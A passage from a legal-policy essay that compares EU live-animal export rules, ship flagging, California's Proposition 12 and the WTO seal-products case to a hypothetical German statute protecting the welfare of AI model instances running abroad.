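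Three years later it is still a proposal. Daniel Buda, a Romanian conservative, and Tilly Metz, a Green from Luxembourg, share responsibility for the text in the European Parliament. They agreed only on technical changes, so their colleagues faced a vote on about 3,000 amendments. According to FACE's *New EU Rules on Animal Transport* (2026), Buda insisted in April that live transport to non-EU countries must continue because farmers depend on it. By May the negotiators had a new timeline, according to Table.Media's *Animal transport* (2026), but the responsible committees had still not voted in mid-June.

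The member states negotiating in the Council have made more progress on the chapter about non-EU countries. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the protection of animals during transport and related operations* (2026) summarizes suggestions from Cyprus, which chaired the talks in the first half of 2026. Under them, the organizer would be more clearly accountable for the entire journey, and the Commission would list rest stations abroad under a set procedure. An authority that considered a trip risky enough could instruct the organizer to hire an inspection body to make on-site checks in the non-EU country.

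Those inspections would address the main weakness of the present system without sending officials abroad. An inspector under contract needs access to the site but no police powers. The obvious drawback is that the company hires its own inspector.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an earlier draft of the articles, would also require organizers to get an authorization, valid for up to five years, before arranging any long trip or any trip to a non-EU country. The authority would suspend the authorization if the organizer no longer met the conditions. An organizer based outside the EU would have to appoint a representative inside it. The draft expressly covers trips from the EU to other countries, which would end the argument about the words "within the Community". It also covers trips into the EU from their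 starting point abroad, which would largely remove the inconsistency that troubled Bot.

None of this is law yet. In early November an open letter in an Austrian newspaper, Entenfellner's *Offener Brief* (2026), pleaded for the reform not to fail, and on December 4 Paduraru accused Romania of trying to weaken it. For now Regulation 1/2005 and the court's reading of it remain in force. (Exporters can sometimes avoid a strict authority by starting from a more lenient state, which the proposal also tries to prevent.)

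### A German permit for exporting weights

Suppose Germany added a departure rule to the AI welfare statute in the invented case, requiring a company to get a permit before it sent a model's weights out of Germany. The company would file a log of planned use, listing the data centers that would run the model, the cloud operators, the approximate number of instances, and how the company would treat them. As in Kempten, the German authority would then check whether the log was realistic and indicated compliance with the statute.

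The word "realistic" would rule out some ordinary business practices. A company that relied on AWS's global routing, for example, could not list the destinations in the log. It would have to choose specific regions, or at least a geography with a published list of regions.

The equivalence test would rarely help the company, because neither Saudi Arabia nor Ohio would normally prevent it from following German law. The exception would be if Ohio required a shutdown that Germany forbade. The company might then offer to store the weights and the full conversation so that it could resume the instance later. It is hard to say whether that would protect the instance equally well. Officials comparing two plans for cattle know a good deal about thirst and exhaustion in cows, but nobody knows as much about what is good or bad for a language model.

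A larger difficulty is that the rule would not apply to anything in the example, because no weights left Germany. The company trained the model in Texas and presumably sent copies from the United States to Frankfurt and Saudi Arabia. Only the United States, as the country of departure, could impose a permit requirement on the 7,000 instances outside Germany.

Germany would have a weaker case for relying on the copy in Frankfurt than the EU had for relying on the landing of American planes. The plane that lands in Frankfurt is the same plane that burned fuel over the Atlantic, whereas the instances in Saudi Arabia never come to Germany. Germany could still make good treatment abroad a condition for offering the model in Germany, but that would be a market-access rule, like California's conditions on the sale of pork.

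### Copies, and the end of the journey

A departure rule has a better chance if a German company instead trains the model in Germany. Germany could then claim authority over the company's conduct abroad based on nationality alone. The permit would mainly help with enforcement, by letting regulators stop an export before it happened.

Even then, copying makes export permits less effective. When Kempten refused clearance, the 62 cattle stayed in Bavaria under German law. A model's weights stay in Germany even if the authority grants the permit, because the company exports only a copy. A refusal therefore works only while no other copy exists abroad. After the first permitted export, the company can make all further copies from the foreign one without sending anything else out of Germany. One exported file can also run on as many chips as the company can rent, whereas two trucks hold a limited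 number of cattle.

The authority could use the permit to limit further copies and the number of instances. It would then depend on the company's reports and on any assets the company kept in Germany. It would also have no equivalent of the border post where a veterinarian can inspect the truck, because the copy leaves over a network.

The judgment offers the least support on how long the protection lasts. Regulation 1/2005 governs a journey, which ends when the last animal is unloaded at its destination. It doesn't govern how the farmer in Andijan keeps the cattle afterwards. A German rule about how a company treats its model in Riyadh would have no such end point. It would resemble a rule on how Uzbek farmers must keep German cows and their calves indefinitely.

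The cattle rule fits a conversation better than it fits a file of weights. The virtual instance, if that is what matters morally, can move from Frankfurt to Ohio partway through a conversation. A German statute could define a conversation as everything from the first request to the last, much as the regulation defines a journey, and require all of it to meet German standards. A company could not apply for a permit before each reply, but the authority could approve its routing plan for several years, like the organizer's authorization in the Council's draft. German law would then apply in Ohio, but only to instances that had begun in Frankfurt. The company could avoid this by keeping each conversation in the country where it started.

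## How livestock exporters avoid strict states

Every authority in the EU must apply the court's ruling on the cattle trip to Uzbekistan, but local officials decide whether a journey plan is realistic, and some are stricter than others. An exporter who expects a refusal in Kempten could move the cattle to another district or country and start the trip there. This is a form of forum shopping, which means arranging operations or disputes so that the most favorable state's law or courts apply. Exporters have a clear reason to do this, though it is hard to show that any have.

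### Longer routes around strict countries

Each EU member state sets its own penalties for breaking Regulation 1/2005, the animal transport law. *Transport of live animals in the EU* (European Court of Auditors, 2023, paragraph 23) describes significant differences in the type and severity of these penalties. It adds that two researchers, van Wagenberg and Baltussen, "discovered" that uneven enforcement "could result in" companies taking a longer route to avoid a stricter country. Their 2021 article covers the socio-economic reasons for long-distance animal transport in the EU.

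The auditors' review is good evidence that penalties differ between countries and that companies therefore have a motive to avoid the strict ones, but not that trucks actually drive around them. The auditors don't name a route or count any trucks, and in their summary they mention only "a risk" that transporters could exploit the differences. They also stress that they reviewed mostly public material and did not carry out an audit.

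Long trips usually have a simpler explanation than avoiding a strict state, and the auditors consider economic factors the main reason for moving live animals. Pigs fattened in Germany are often born in Denmark or the Netherlands, and calves from France, Ireland and Lithuania often go to Spain or Italy. To identify a legal detour, a researcher would need to know the route a truck took and the shorter one its driver did not take, and then rule out ordinary reasons such as traffic or a full rest station. The EU built its databases to control disease, so they are little help with this.

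Some companies may have little reason to detour around strict states, because breaking the rules costs them so little. In 2020 member states reported more than 900,000 checks and almost 8,000 sanctions, less than one sanction per hundred checks. *The Road to Reform*, an Animal Law Europe brief that campaigns for stricter rules, cites research for the European Parliament that found breaches in 40 percent of inspections. The research also found that paying a fine is often cheaper than making sure the animals are fit to travel. The sanction and breach figures come from different counts, so they can't be combined to show what share of breaches led to sanctions.

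To change this, the governments negotiating the new transport law are discussing minimum fines based on what a company gained from the breach and common numerical thresholds for serious infringements, according to a June 2026 summary from the Council of the European Union. Both would narrow the national differences that make a detour worthwhile.

### Where did Germany's cattle go?

The German government thinks exporters should ship meat and genetic material instead of live animals whenever they can't ensure compliance along the whole route. Germany's live-animal exports have almost disappeared, as one would expect if exporters were avoiding the country for this reason. The figures are from the government's August 2026 reply to members of the Left party, the Bundestag's *Tiertransporte aus Deutschland in Drittstaaten* (2026).

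| Year | Cattle cleared for all non-EU states | Of these, Turkey | Russia | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 213,886 | 70,755 | 46,395 | not listed |
| 2018 | 186,015 | 32,724 | 52,352 | not listed |
| 2019 | 138,313 | 4,891 | 73,243 | not listed |
| 2020 | 104,213 | 3,985 | 35,597 | not listed |
| 2021 | 94,017 | 512 | 45,172 | 17,739 |
| 2022 | 48,449 | 1,472 | 349 | 10,459 |
| 2023 | 38,051 | 4,422 | 578 | 13,822 |
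| 2024 | 21,209 | 13,292 | 0 | not listed |
| 2025 | 6,613 | 0 | 0 | not listed |

The German government says it has no firm findings on what causes the yearly swings, but it suspects that trade restrictions imposed by the EU or by importing countries explain some of them. It links the low figure for 2025 to animal disease, including an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in Germany early that year. It also points to its own policy on veterinary certificates, the health papers that accompany exported animals. Germany has negotiated no new certificates for fattening and slaughter animals since 2010, or for breeding cattle since 2023.

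The certificates probably explain less of the fall than the government suggests. Exports had dropped 77 percent by 2022, before Germany stopped negotiating certificates for breeding cattle. The 2010 decision came seven years before the figures begin, although older certificates may have gone out of use one by one.

Trade restrictions and disease fit the numbers better. Turkey accounts for about seven-eighths of the fall between 2017 and 2019, and for most of the fall in 2025. Russia, which invaded Ukraine in February 2022, accounts for nearly all of the fall that year. When exports to one large buyer stop so suddenly, a closed market is a more likely cause than exporters gradually finding easier places to start. The United Kingdom also distorts the comparison, because the tables include it only from 2021 to 2023. Without it, exports fell only from 24,229 to 21,209 between 2023 and 2024. (The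 2021 table also lists 164 cattle sent to France, an EU member, so the records aren't perfect.)

None of this proves that fewer German cattle made the trip, because the tables cover only animals that German offices cleared for a non-EU country. If a farmer in Saxony sells a heifer to a dealer in another EU country, and the dealer ships her to Turkey, the German export figures don't include her. Buyers outside the EU were still finding European animals. Animal Law Europe cites trade data showing that the EU exported more than 4.3 million cattle, sheep and pigs in 2022.

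To find out how many of those animals came from Germany, someone would have to trace them through two countries' records. Animal Law Europe points out that member states don't have to record an export in TRACES, the EU's database of animal movements, unless the animals pass through another member state. It is just as hard to tell whether refusals pushed exporters elsewhere. When the Left party asked how many calf transports the authorities had stopped before departure, the government replied that it had no information because no law requires anyone to report this.

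A shift between German states is more suggestive. Between 2017 and 2019, the number of cattle cleared for export to Uzbekistan fell from 19,831 to 3,388 in Lower Saxony and rose from 231 to 14,095 in Brandenburg. Germany's total exports to Uzbekistan fell by a third over the same period, so rising demand can't explain Brandenburg's growth. Lower Saxony also stopped clearing cattle for Azerbaijan and Turkmenistan, but it more than tripled its clearances for Morocco, so it had not stopped approving exports in general.

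Exporters may have switched to Brandenburg because veterinarians in Lower Saxony became stricter about long journeys east, but the numbers would look the same if a large dealer had moved its business to Brandenburg, which borders Poland. The government gives no reason for the shift.

### Assembly centers and artificial addresses

An exporter can also change where a trip legally begins. Dealers gather animals from several farms at assembly centers until they can fill a truck. The campaign group Compassion in World Farming found that over 60 percent of journeys in its data started at one of these centers. The journey plan then leaves out the hours the animals already spent traveling from the farm. In "assembly center hopping", a dealer moves calves from one center to the next, so that a long trip is recorded as several shorter ones.

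The February 2026 draft from the Council of the European Union would require organizers of journeys that start at an assembly center to count the time the animals had spent traveling there as part of the journey. Animals that had already exceeded the permitted time could not be loaded.

The draft also contains an anti-circumvention clause, a rule against meeting a law's conditions only in form. Poland proposed it while chairing talks in the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2025. According to a Council progress report, several governments wanted to be able to respond when companies evaded or artificially created the conditions for a permit. The clause would require member states to refuse a permit to anyone found to have created the conditions for it "artificially, contrary to the objectives" of the regulation.

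Suppose a German exporter rents a mailbox in a more lenient country and applies for its permit there. The draft requires EU companies to apply in the country where they are established, and the mailbox would meet that requirement on paper. The clause would let the authority disregard the mailbox.

The wording resembles a test from an older case about farm exports, *Emsland-Stärke* (2000). A German company collected EU export subsidies for potato starch products that it sent to Switzerland, and the goods came straight back into the EU. The Court of Justice held that a company abuses EU law if it formally follows the rules but defeats their purpose, and it artificially created the conditions to gain an advantage. An authority therefore needs evidence of both what the company did and what it intended.

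The clause has two weaknesses. It doesn't apply to an exporter that really moves its trucks and staff to a lenient country, because such a move isn't artificial. It also relies on the lenient country's officials to enforce it, and they may be glad to have the business. The draft helps a little with the second problem by letting those officials suspend a permit on evidence from another member state.

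### Ships and their flags

Shipowners openly choose among legal systems by deciding where to register their ships. The country that registers a ship, called its flag state, normally has exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, where no country has territory. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state but does not define one. Many countries register ships for foreign owners who have little other connection to the country.

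Critics call such a register a flag of convenience. Owners use these registers to pay lower taxes and fees and to hire cheaper foreign crews. The worst registers also inspect very little, which matters to the owner of an old ship that would need expensive repairs under a stricter flag. (An open register isn't necessarily a lax one. Liberia and the Marshall Islands register many foreign-owned ships and have generally had good inspection records.)

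Livestock ships tend to be old. Animal Law Europe cites a 2024 report by two campaign groups on 64 ships that EU countries had approved for carrying animals. On average, the ships were 43 years old and authorities had detained them five times each. Half flew "black" flags, which belong to countries with poor safety and compliance records.

Coastal states can respond when a ship comes into port, because it is then on their territory. Under the Paris Memorandum of 1982, maritime authorities in Europe and Canada inspect foreign ships and detain those that break international rules on safety, pollution or working conditions. They also rank flag states by their ships' records and inspect ships from poorly ranked states more often. A port can ban a ship after repeated detentions. This system, called port-state control, doesn't need the flag state's consent, and ships from states that have not signed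 a convention get no better treatment than other ships.

These inspectors mainly check the ship, since the shipping conventions don't specify how much water cattle should get. The EU requires a separate approval for livestock ships, and the Council's February draft would limit it to ships whose flags are on the high or medium list of the Paris rankings. A veterinarian would travel on the ship's first voyage, and the ship could make further voyages only if the veterinarian found no serious problems or the owner corrected them. The first voyage would have to start in the country where the owner applied for approval, which would make it harder to choose a lenient authority for a ship that loads elsewhere.

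If the rankings stayed the same, about half of the 64 ships would have to change flags or leave the trade. Changing flags is fairly easy, but under this rule an owner would have to choose a flag with a better record.

### Two ships that nobody would unload

The *Karim Allah* left Cartagena in Spain on December 17, 2020, with 895 cattle for sale in Turkey, and the *Elbeik* left Tarragona the next day with nearly 1,800. *The Long Trail* (Pinedo and Trujillo, 2021) reported that, according to the Spanish government, the animals had clean veterinary certificates. Turkey still refused the *Karim Allah* because it feared bluetongue, which can make cattle lame but doesn't affect humans.

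The ship headed to Libya next. In *Questions about the livestock vessels Elbeik and Karim Allah*, the EU lawmaker Anja Hazekamp (2021) told the European Commission that Libya had turned both ships away in mid-January and that both had EU approval. A chronology in *cattle days without food due to politics*, a post by the animal welfare group VALE, places the *Karim Allah* at Augusta in Sicily in late January and off Sardinia on February 19.

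The *Elbeik* waited 15 days at Tripoli before leaving with its full load, according to Eurogroup for Animals' *New animal welfare crisis*. Observers later spotted it at Lampedusa, Alexandria and Cyprus, and an anonymous source told the group's member organization that the ship was running out of feed.

The *Karim Allah* docked at Cartagena on February 25, more than two months after leaving. Government veterinarians concluded in a confidential report that the cattle were no longer fit for transport and should be killed, according to Reuters' *Spanish report calls for cull of over 850 cattle on pariah ship* (2021). On February 27, Spain confirmed that the owners had to slaughter them, according to DW's *Spain orders culling of bulls aboard Karim Allah* (2021). Spanish News Today's *880 cattle on Karim Allah await slaughter and Cartagena rejects the Elbeik* reports that Cartagena at first rejected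 another ship, the *Elbeik*, and that the EU pressed Spain to resolve the situation. The *Elbeik* returned in March, and its surviving cattle were also killed.

Spain had approved the departure of the animals on the *Karim Allah*, and Lebanon had registered the ship. Turkey and Libya were the intended markets, and the ship had called in Italy. Each of these states could have claimed some authority over the ship or its cargo, but none had a clear duty to take the animals in. Animal Law Europe notes that EU law doesn't require exporters to bring animals back immediately when a country refuses them. In 2024 a similar gap left 69 pregnant cows stranded for weeks at the border between Bulgaria and Turkey.

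A state's jurisdiction to make laws doesn't oblige it to look after anyone. The Council's draft is meant to fill part of this gap by giving duties to companies. One organizer would have to plan the land and sea parts of a trip together, and the transporter would need a contingency plan suited to the destination, but neither duty would force a port to let the animals off.

An AI welfare statute could likewise make the developer responsible for a model wherever it ran. If a Saudi data center canceled its contract and no other country admitted the model, the emergency would probably be less severe than for animals stranded at sea, because the company could store the weights. The company would face a problem like the *Karim Allah*'s only if the law treated deletion or a long suspension as a harm.

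### Registering a model in a lax state

Suppose a small country opens a register for AI models and imposes no welfare rules. The California company registers its model there and tells Germany that only the small country's law applies.

Germany would have no reason to accept this. States respect a ship's flag because treaties and long custom require it, and no treaty gives models a nationality. A ship's flag also does not exempt it from local law in port, and the 3,000 instances in Germany run in a building on German territory. Registration would matter more for a data center on a ship or a satellite, because the flag state's law would normally apply on the high seas, and under the Outer Space Treaty a state keeps jurisdiction over the space objects it registers.

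Moving the model to a company in the lax country might do more, because the American claim based on nationality would be less direct if a foreign subsidiary owned the weights and signed the data center contracts. An American statute could include an anti-circumvention clause like the Council's to disregard a subsidiary with no staff or chips of its own.

The clause would not help Germany if the company moved its 3,000 instances to Ohio, because they would really run there and the move would not be artificial. The move would also cost much less than a detour with cattle. A truck that avoids a strict country uses more fuel and driving time, whereas AWS gives a discount for global routing. The weak evidence that trucks take detours is therefore a poor guide to what AI companies would do. The main limits would be the number of chips available elsewhere and customers who need their data processed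 in Germany.

If the number of instances in Germany fell from 3,000 to 100, the company might have improved its treatment of models, lost customers, or sent the same work to Ohio. As with cattle, a German regulator could not tell which from the domestic count alone. The regulator would also need to know how many requests from German users the company answered abroad and how it treated the instances that answered them.

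Even a German rule that kept applying to a conversation after it moved abroad would need to prevent a version of assembly center hopping. The company could close a conversation in Frankfurt, copy its text into a new one in Ohio and claim that German law had never applied to the second. A rule modeled on the Council's draft would treat the two as one conversation whenever the company copied the text.

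### A port check for a network service

Port inspections work because the ship has to come to the port. The inspector boards the vessel that crossed the sea and can hold it there until the owner repairs it. When a user in Munich gets a reply from an instance in Ohio, only the text enters Germany. A German inspector could read all of it without learning how the company treated the instance.

The data center in Frankfurt would be the closest thing to a port, because officials could examine the machines and their logs there. But inspections there would miss the 7,000 instances elsewhere, including any that served German users. Germany could instead block the service at the network level, though users could get around this with software that makes them appear to be in another country.

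A more practical check would come before the company sold access in Germany. The company would have to submit records of how it treated its models abroad and let an independent auditor verify them. Germany could borrow from the Council's plan for livestock ships and require fewer checks for instances in countries with good inspection records. But no country has such a record yet, and the Paris rankings are based on years of inspections under standards that many countries had already agreed on. German officials would be judging Ohio by a German standard that Ohio, in the example, has rejected.

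Germany would also need other countries to join in. A port ban hurts a shipowner because it can close ports across a region, but a ban in Germany alone would leave the California company free to sell everywhere else. The company would have to decide whether the German market was worth changing how it treats its models. Pork producers faced the same decision when California set conditions on the meat sold there.

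## California's pork law: welfare conditions on what may be sold

California imports almost all the pork it eats, so a law about pig farms in California would have protected very few pigs. Proposition 12, which the state's voters approved in 2018, instead forbids the sale in California of whole cuts of pork from a breeding pig that a farmer confined "in a cruel manner", or from her immediate offspring. This is a market-access rule, which lets sellers offer a product in a state only if it was produced in a certain way, wherever it was produced. It applies to sellers bringing goods into a market, unlike the EU's departure rule for cattle, which applies to exporters.

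### What a sow must have

Proposition 12 treats confinement as cruel if it prevents a pig from lying down, standing up, fully extending her limbs or turning around freely. A sow must also have at least 24 square feet, which SCOTUSblog compares to two bath towels. The gestation crates common in the industry measure about 2 by 7 feet, according to *Save Our Bacon Act an Assault on American Values* (2026), a fact sheet from the Center for Humane Economy, a campaign group. A crate that size provides only about 14 square feet, and a sow can't turn around in it.

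The law applies to anyone who sells the pork in California and knows, or should know, how the sow was kept. A farmer in Iowa who sells only in Illinois can keep using crates, but one who wants to supply California needs a certificate. A state inspector or an accredited private certifier issues it after checking the farm. California has no authority to send inspectors to Iowa, but farmers who want the certificate agree to inspections.

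According to ABC 17 News' *Justices back Calif. law requiring more space for pigs*, the producers who challenged the law said that Californians eat 13 percent of the pork consumed in the United States and that nearly all of it comes from hogs raised in other states. They estimated that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent. The Center for a Humane Economy says California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law, together make up only 6 percent of the market. The two sides may be counting different things, since Proposition 12 doesn't cover ground pork or hot dogs.

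### The producers' two arguments

The National Pork Producers Council and the American Farm Bureau Federation sued under the Commerce Clause of the US Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts read the clause as limiting states even when Congress has passed no law, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. It mainly stops a state from favoring its own businesses by burdening competitors elsewhere. The producers conceded that Proposition 12 treated Californian and other farmers alike, so they couldn't rely on that rule.

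The pork producers argued first that the Constitution almost always forbids a state law that in practice controls commerce outside the state. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). The producers had relied on three older cases about the prices of milk, liquor and beer. In the milk case, New York had barred dairy farmers in other states from selling milk there for less than the minimum price it guaranteed its own farmers. The Court found that all three laws were protectionist, so the cases did not establish a separate rule about effects outside the state. It added that virtually all state laws have such effects, and that the producers' rule would have cast doubt on many laws that nobody questions.

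The second argument came from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a case about an Arizona order that growers pack their cantaloupes in the state. Under *Pike*, a court can strike down even an evenhanded law if its burden on interstate trade is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. The challenger must first show a substantial burden, which the court then weighs against the benefits. The justices split differently on these two questions.

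| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Is a state law almost always invalid if it controls commerce elsewhere? | None | All nine |
| Did the producers plausibly allege a substantial burden? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Barrett | Gorsuch, Thomas, Sotomayor, Kagan |
| Can a court weigh this burden against this law's benefits? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson, Sotomayor, Kagan | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett |
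| Should the suit continue? | Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Gorsuch, Thomas, Barrett, Sotomayor, Kagan |

The producers' suit could continue only if five justices believed both that the burden might be substantial and that a court could weigh it. Each proposition had a majority, but only four justices accepted both, so the producers lost 5 to 4.

Justice Gorsuch saw no substantial burden because farmers could convert their farms, keep the pork for California separate, or stop selling there. In his view, some producers losing sales to others did not in itself burden trade. Justice Barrett disagreed with him about the burden but thought no court could compare the cost of new barns with voters' moral objection to crates.

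The ruling is therefore less secure than its outcome suggests. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) concludes that *Pike* survives, though challengers will probably have to allege discrimination to use it. If an American state set welfare conditions on the AI systems that may be sold there, judges who still applied *Pike* would have to weigh a company's computing costs against voters' concern for systems that may not feel anything. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett would presumably leave that judgment to voters.

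### Back to court, and to Congress

Iowa's pork producers brought a second suit, making a claim that the plaintiffs in the first had given up. They argued that Proposition 12 discriminates against out-of-state farmers because an earlier law had given California's farmers a head start on converting their barns. The lower courts dismissed the suit, and in June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear it. The next month the federal government sued California over its egg rules, including those in Proposition 12, arguing that a federal egg-inspection statute overrides them.

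States' reach still has limits after *Ross*. In 2025 a federal appeals court upheld an order blocking a Minnesota law against excessive increases in generic drug prices, because the law controlled the prices manufacturers charged in sales outside Minnesota. Proposition 12, by contrast, attaches its condition to sales in California.

Opponents of the pork law had better prospects in Congress, which can override state rules on interstate trade. On April 30, 2026, the House of Representatives passed a farm bill with a provision, Save Our Bacon, that would have canceled California's ban on pork from crated pigs in other states. The Senate's agriculture committee rejected its own farm bill 11 to 10 in August (Smith, 2026, *Prop 12 battle continues as farm bill stalls again*). In September, the committee approved a version without the provision (Moynihan, 2026, *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could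 lose my market’*).

The provision divided both Republicans and farmers. G.T. Thompson, the Republican who chairs the House committee, insisted on including some version of it, while other House Republicans warned that this could keep the whole bill from passing, according to SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026). Joe Maxwell, a Missouri hog farmer whose advocacy group opposes the provision, told Moynihan that he earns about 5 percent more for hogs he sells in California. Large companies such as Tyson and Seaboard had supported overturning Proposition 12, but the Center for a Humane Economy reports that they now supply California too. A producer that has paid to comply may have reason to defend the rule against cheaper competitors.

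In early December the negotiators agreed on a text without the provision, according to Farm Policy News' *Farm Bill Deal Reached* (2026). The News International's *Farm bill 2.0* (2026) reports that they want Congress to pass it by the end of the year. The campaign group Humane World for Animals has already announced the provision's defeat in *Major victory*. That is a little early, since the bill isn't law yet and a later Congress could try again to pass the provision.

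### Seal products at the World Trade Organization

No legislature can settle a dispute between the EU and Canada as Congress can settle one between California and Iowa. Governments instead challenge each other's market-access rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose members agree to limits on discrimination in trade.

In 2009 the EU banned the sale of seal products because many Europeans objected to the suffering that seal hunts cause. It made exceptions for products from hunts by Inuit and other indigenous communities, and for small-scale hunts meant to manage marine resources. Canada and Norway challenged the ban at the WTO. In *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the WTO's Appellate Body found that the ban favored Greenland, because virtually all of Greenland's seal products qualified for the Inuit exception and most of Canada's and Norway's did not.

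The EU defended the ban under a clause in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade that allows measures "necessary to protect public morals", and the Appellate Body accepted that defense. Canada had objected that the EU tolerated similar suffering in its own slaughterhouses and deer hunts. The Appellate Body replied that a government need not protect against every similar moral concern to the same degree. It also agreed that an exception for products from hunts certified as humane would be too hard to monitor.

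But a government that relies on this defense must also apply its measure without "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination", and the EU lost on this point. Inuit hunts can cause the same suffering as commercial ones, and the EU had not explained how its exception for indigenous hunts fitted its concern for seals. The exception's criteria were also loose enough that some hunts close to commercial ones might qualify. And the EU had done less to help Canadian Inuit than Greenlandic Inuit use the exception. In 2015 the EU kept the ban but dropped a separate exception for marine management and added a welfare condition to the one for indigenous hunts.

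The case is the best international precedent for a market-access rule based on animal welfare. But the Appellate Body declined to decide a question that matters here, whether the public-morals defense has territorial limits, because the parties had not argued it. It noted that the ban addressed hunts inside and outside the EU and the moral concerns of people in the EU.

Access to an AI model would probably count as a service, and the WTO's agreement on services has a similar public-morals clause. The United States relied on that clause to defend a ban on online betting in *US – Gambling* (2005). The Appellate Body accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals or public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied the same ban to domestic companies taking bets on horse races. A German welfare rule would be open to a similar objection if it exempted German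 developers.

### The AI Act's reach

The EU already uses market access to regulate AI made abroad, in order to protect people. Article 2 of its AI Act covers any provider that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also covers providers and deployers (businesses and agencies that use an AI system) outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union".

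According to the Act's preamble, the second rule is meant to prevent evasion. Otherwise, an EU company could hire a contractor abroad to run a high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, and send back only the results. The preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the Union, but the article itself does not mention intent, so it is unclear whether the Act covers an American provider whose output ends up in Germany though nobody planned it.

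Article 2 has applied since February 2, 2025, but its reach matters only where the Act's other duties are in force. The duties for developers of general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and most of the remaining provisions on August 2, 2026. Amendments adopted in 2026 postponed the rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws.

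Some of these duties concern how a developer made its system as well as what the finished system does. For example, providers of high-risk systems will have to meet standards for their training data, and the Act's copyright duties for general-purpose models also concern training. An AI welfare statute could use the same connecting factor, but it would protect the model, which might never enter the Union, instead of people inside it.

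The AI Act might also prevent Germany from passing such a statute alone. According to its preamble, the Act stops member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems unless it expressly authorizes them to. Germany could reply that the Act protects people's health, safety and rights and doesn't deal with the welfare of AI. The Court of Justice would have to decide whether that leaves room for a national rule. The EU could avoid the problem by passing its own statute, which could close a much larger market to systems that don't comply.

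### All 10,000 instances, or only those that serve Germans?

Suppose Germany is allowed to act, and it bars the California company from selling its model's services there unless the company treats all 10,000 instances as German law requires. German officials could enforce this by blocking sales within Germany, and the company would have to change its practice in three countries or give up its German customers.

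The German rule goes well beyond Proposition 12, which covers only the sows that produce pork sold in California. A company can sell pork there and still keep its other sows in crates. To match the German rule, California would have to ban a company's pork unless every sow the company owned had 24 square feet, including those whose offspring are sold as pork in Texas. Companies would then have only two of the three choices Gorsuch described, because separating the pork sold in California would no longer be enough to comply.

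A narrower German rule would apply only to instances that serve users in Germany. If 1,500 of the 10,000 were doing so at some moment, some of them in Frankfurt and the rest in Ohio, the company would have to follow German law for those 1,500. It could treat the others however local law allowed. (The territorial part of the German statute would still protect every instance running in Germany, whoever it served.)

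The narrower rule is easier to justify. Part of the EU's moral concern about seals was that European consumers took part in a trade that depended on cruel hunts. A German user has a similar link to an instance in Ohio that answers her question. Her only link to an instance in Riyadh that answers someone in Jeddah is that she helps pay the company that runs both. That is enough reason for her to boycott the company, but a weaker reason for Germany to close the market to everyone.

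If Germany aims to protect models for their own sake, it should want a broader rule, because that would protect more instances. The morals of German consumers give no reason to distinguish between two instances that receive the same treatment. But those morals are Germany's link to instances outside its territory, so its best legal argument supports a narrower rule than that aim would require.

### Separating pork and separating instances

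Producers can separate pork that meets California's rule from other pork because each cut comes from one animal, whose mother lived on one farm. They keep the sows housed to California's standard in separate barns, process the meat from their offspring separately and send the paperwork with it. This costs money, but it lets them sell the rest of their pork wherever no such rule applies.

A developer could often separate instances more cheaply. It usually knows which account sent a request and roughly where the user is, and its software already assigns each request to a server. It could send German requests to separate machines, or keep them on the same machines and apply different rules. For example, if the German law limited how long a company could let a user abuse an instance, the company could end abusive conversations early only for users in Germany.

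Some users would be hard to assign to a country. A tourist from Munich might use the model in Ohio, a user in Germany might hide her location, and a Spanish company might build the model into an app and sell it to Germans. Germany could borrow Proposition 12's standard and hold the developer responsible only if it knew, or should have known, that it was serving someone in Germany.

How easily the company can separate German conversations from others also depends on what the statute protects. If it protects each conversation's virtual instance, the company can sort conversations by user. If it protects the hardware, sorting is harder because German and other conversations share chips. The company would have to reserve chips for German requests or apply German law to every conversation on a shared chip.

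Compliance becomes harder still if the German law forbids a method of training. All 10,000 instances run on copies of the same weights, so the company would have to train a second model to give German customers compliant weights. Even a narrow rule on training would therefore tend to govern the model everywhere.

Economists and lawyers call this kind of spread the California effect. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* describes how companies sometimes follow a strict state's rules everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. He takes his criteria from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who argues that the effect requires a large market, a capable regulator and strict standards. Companies must also be unable to avoid the rule by moving the regulated thing elsewhere, and making different versions for different markets must be impractical.

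Before the EU had finished its AI Act, Josephson estimated about an 80 percent chance of such an effect for a Californian rule on personal data in training. He estimated only about 20 percent for a rule triggered by the amount of computing used in training, partly because a company could save a less-trained version of the model and sell that one in California. These are one author's estimates, but the same reasoning applies to welfare rules. A rule on training would probably spread if the German market was worth keeping, but a rule on how the company runs each conversation probably wouldn't.

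The pork market gives this some support. According to the Center for a Humane Economy, 192 of 194 markets, including foreign countries, remain open to pork from crated sows. It also reports that over 45 percent of US pork production no longer uses gestation crates, far more than California and Massachusetts need. The excess could mean the laws had effects elsewhere, but the group describes the move away from crates as a 25-year trend, which began long before Proposition 12.

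### Should large markets decide for everyone?

Justice Kavanaugh objected that Proposition 12 in effect regulates pig farming nationwide. He called this a "California knows best economic philosophy", as quoted in the American Bar Association's *supreme court ends looming legal threat*, and feared that other states would copy it. Iowa's farmers can't vote in California, but he thought California's share of the market left them little choice but to comply.

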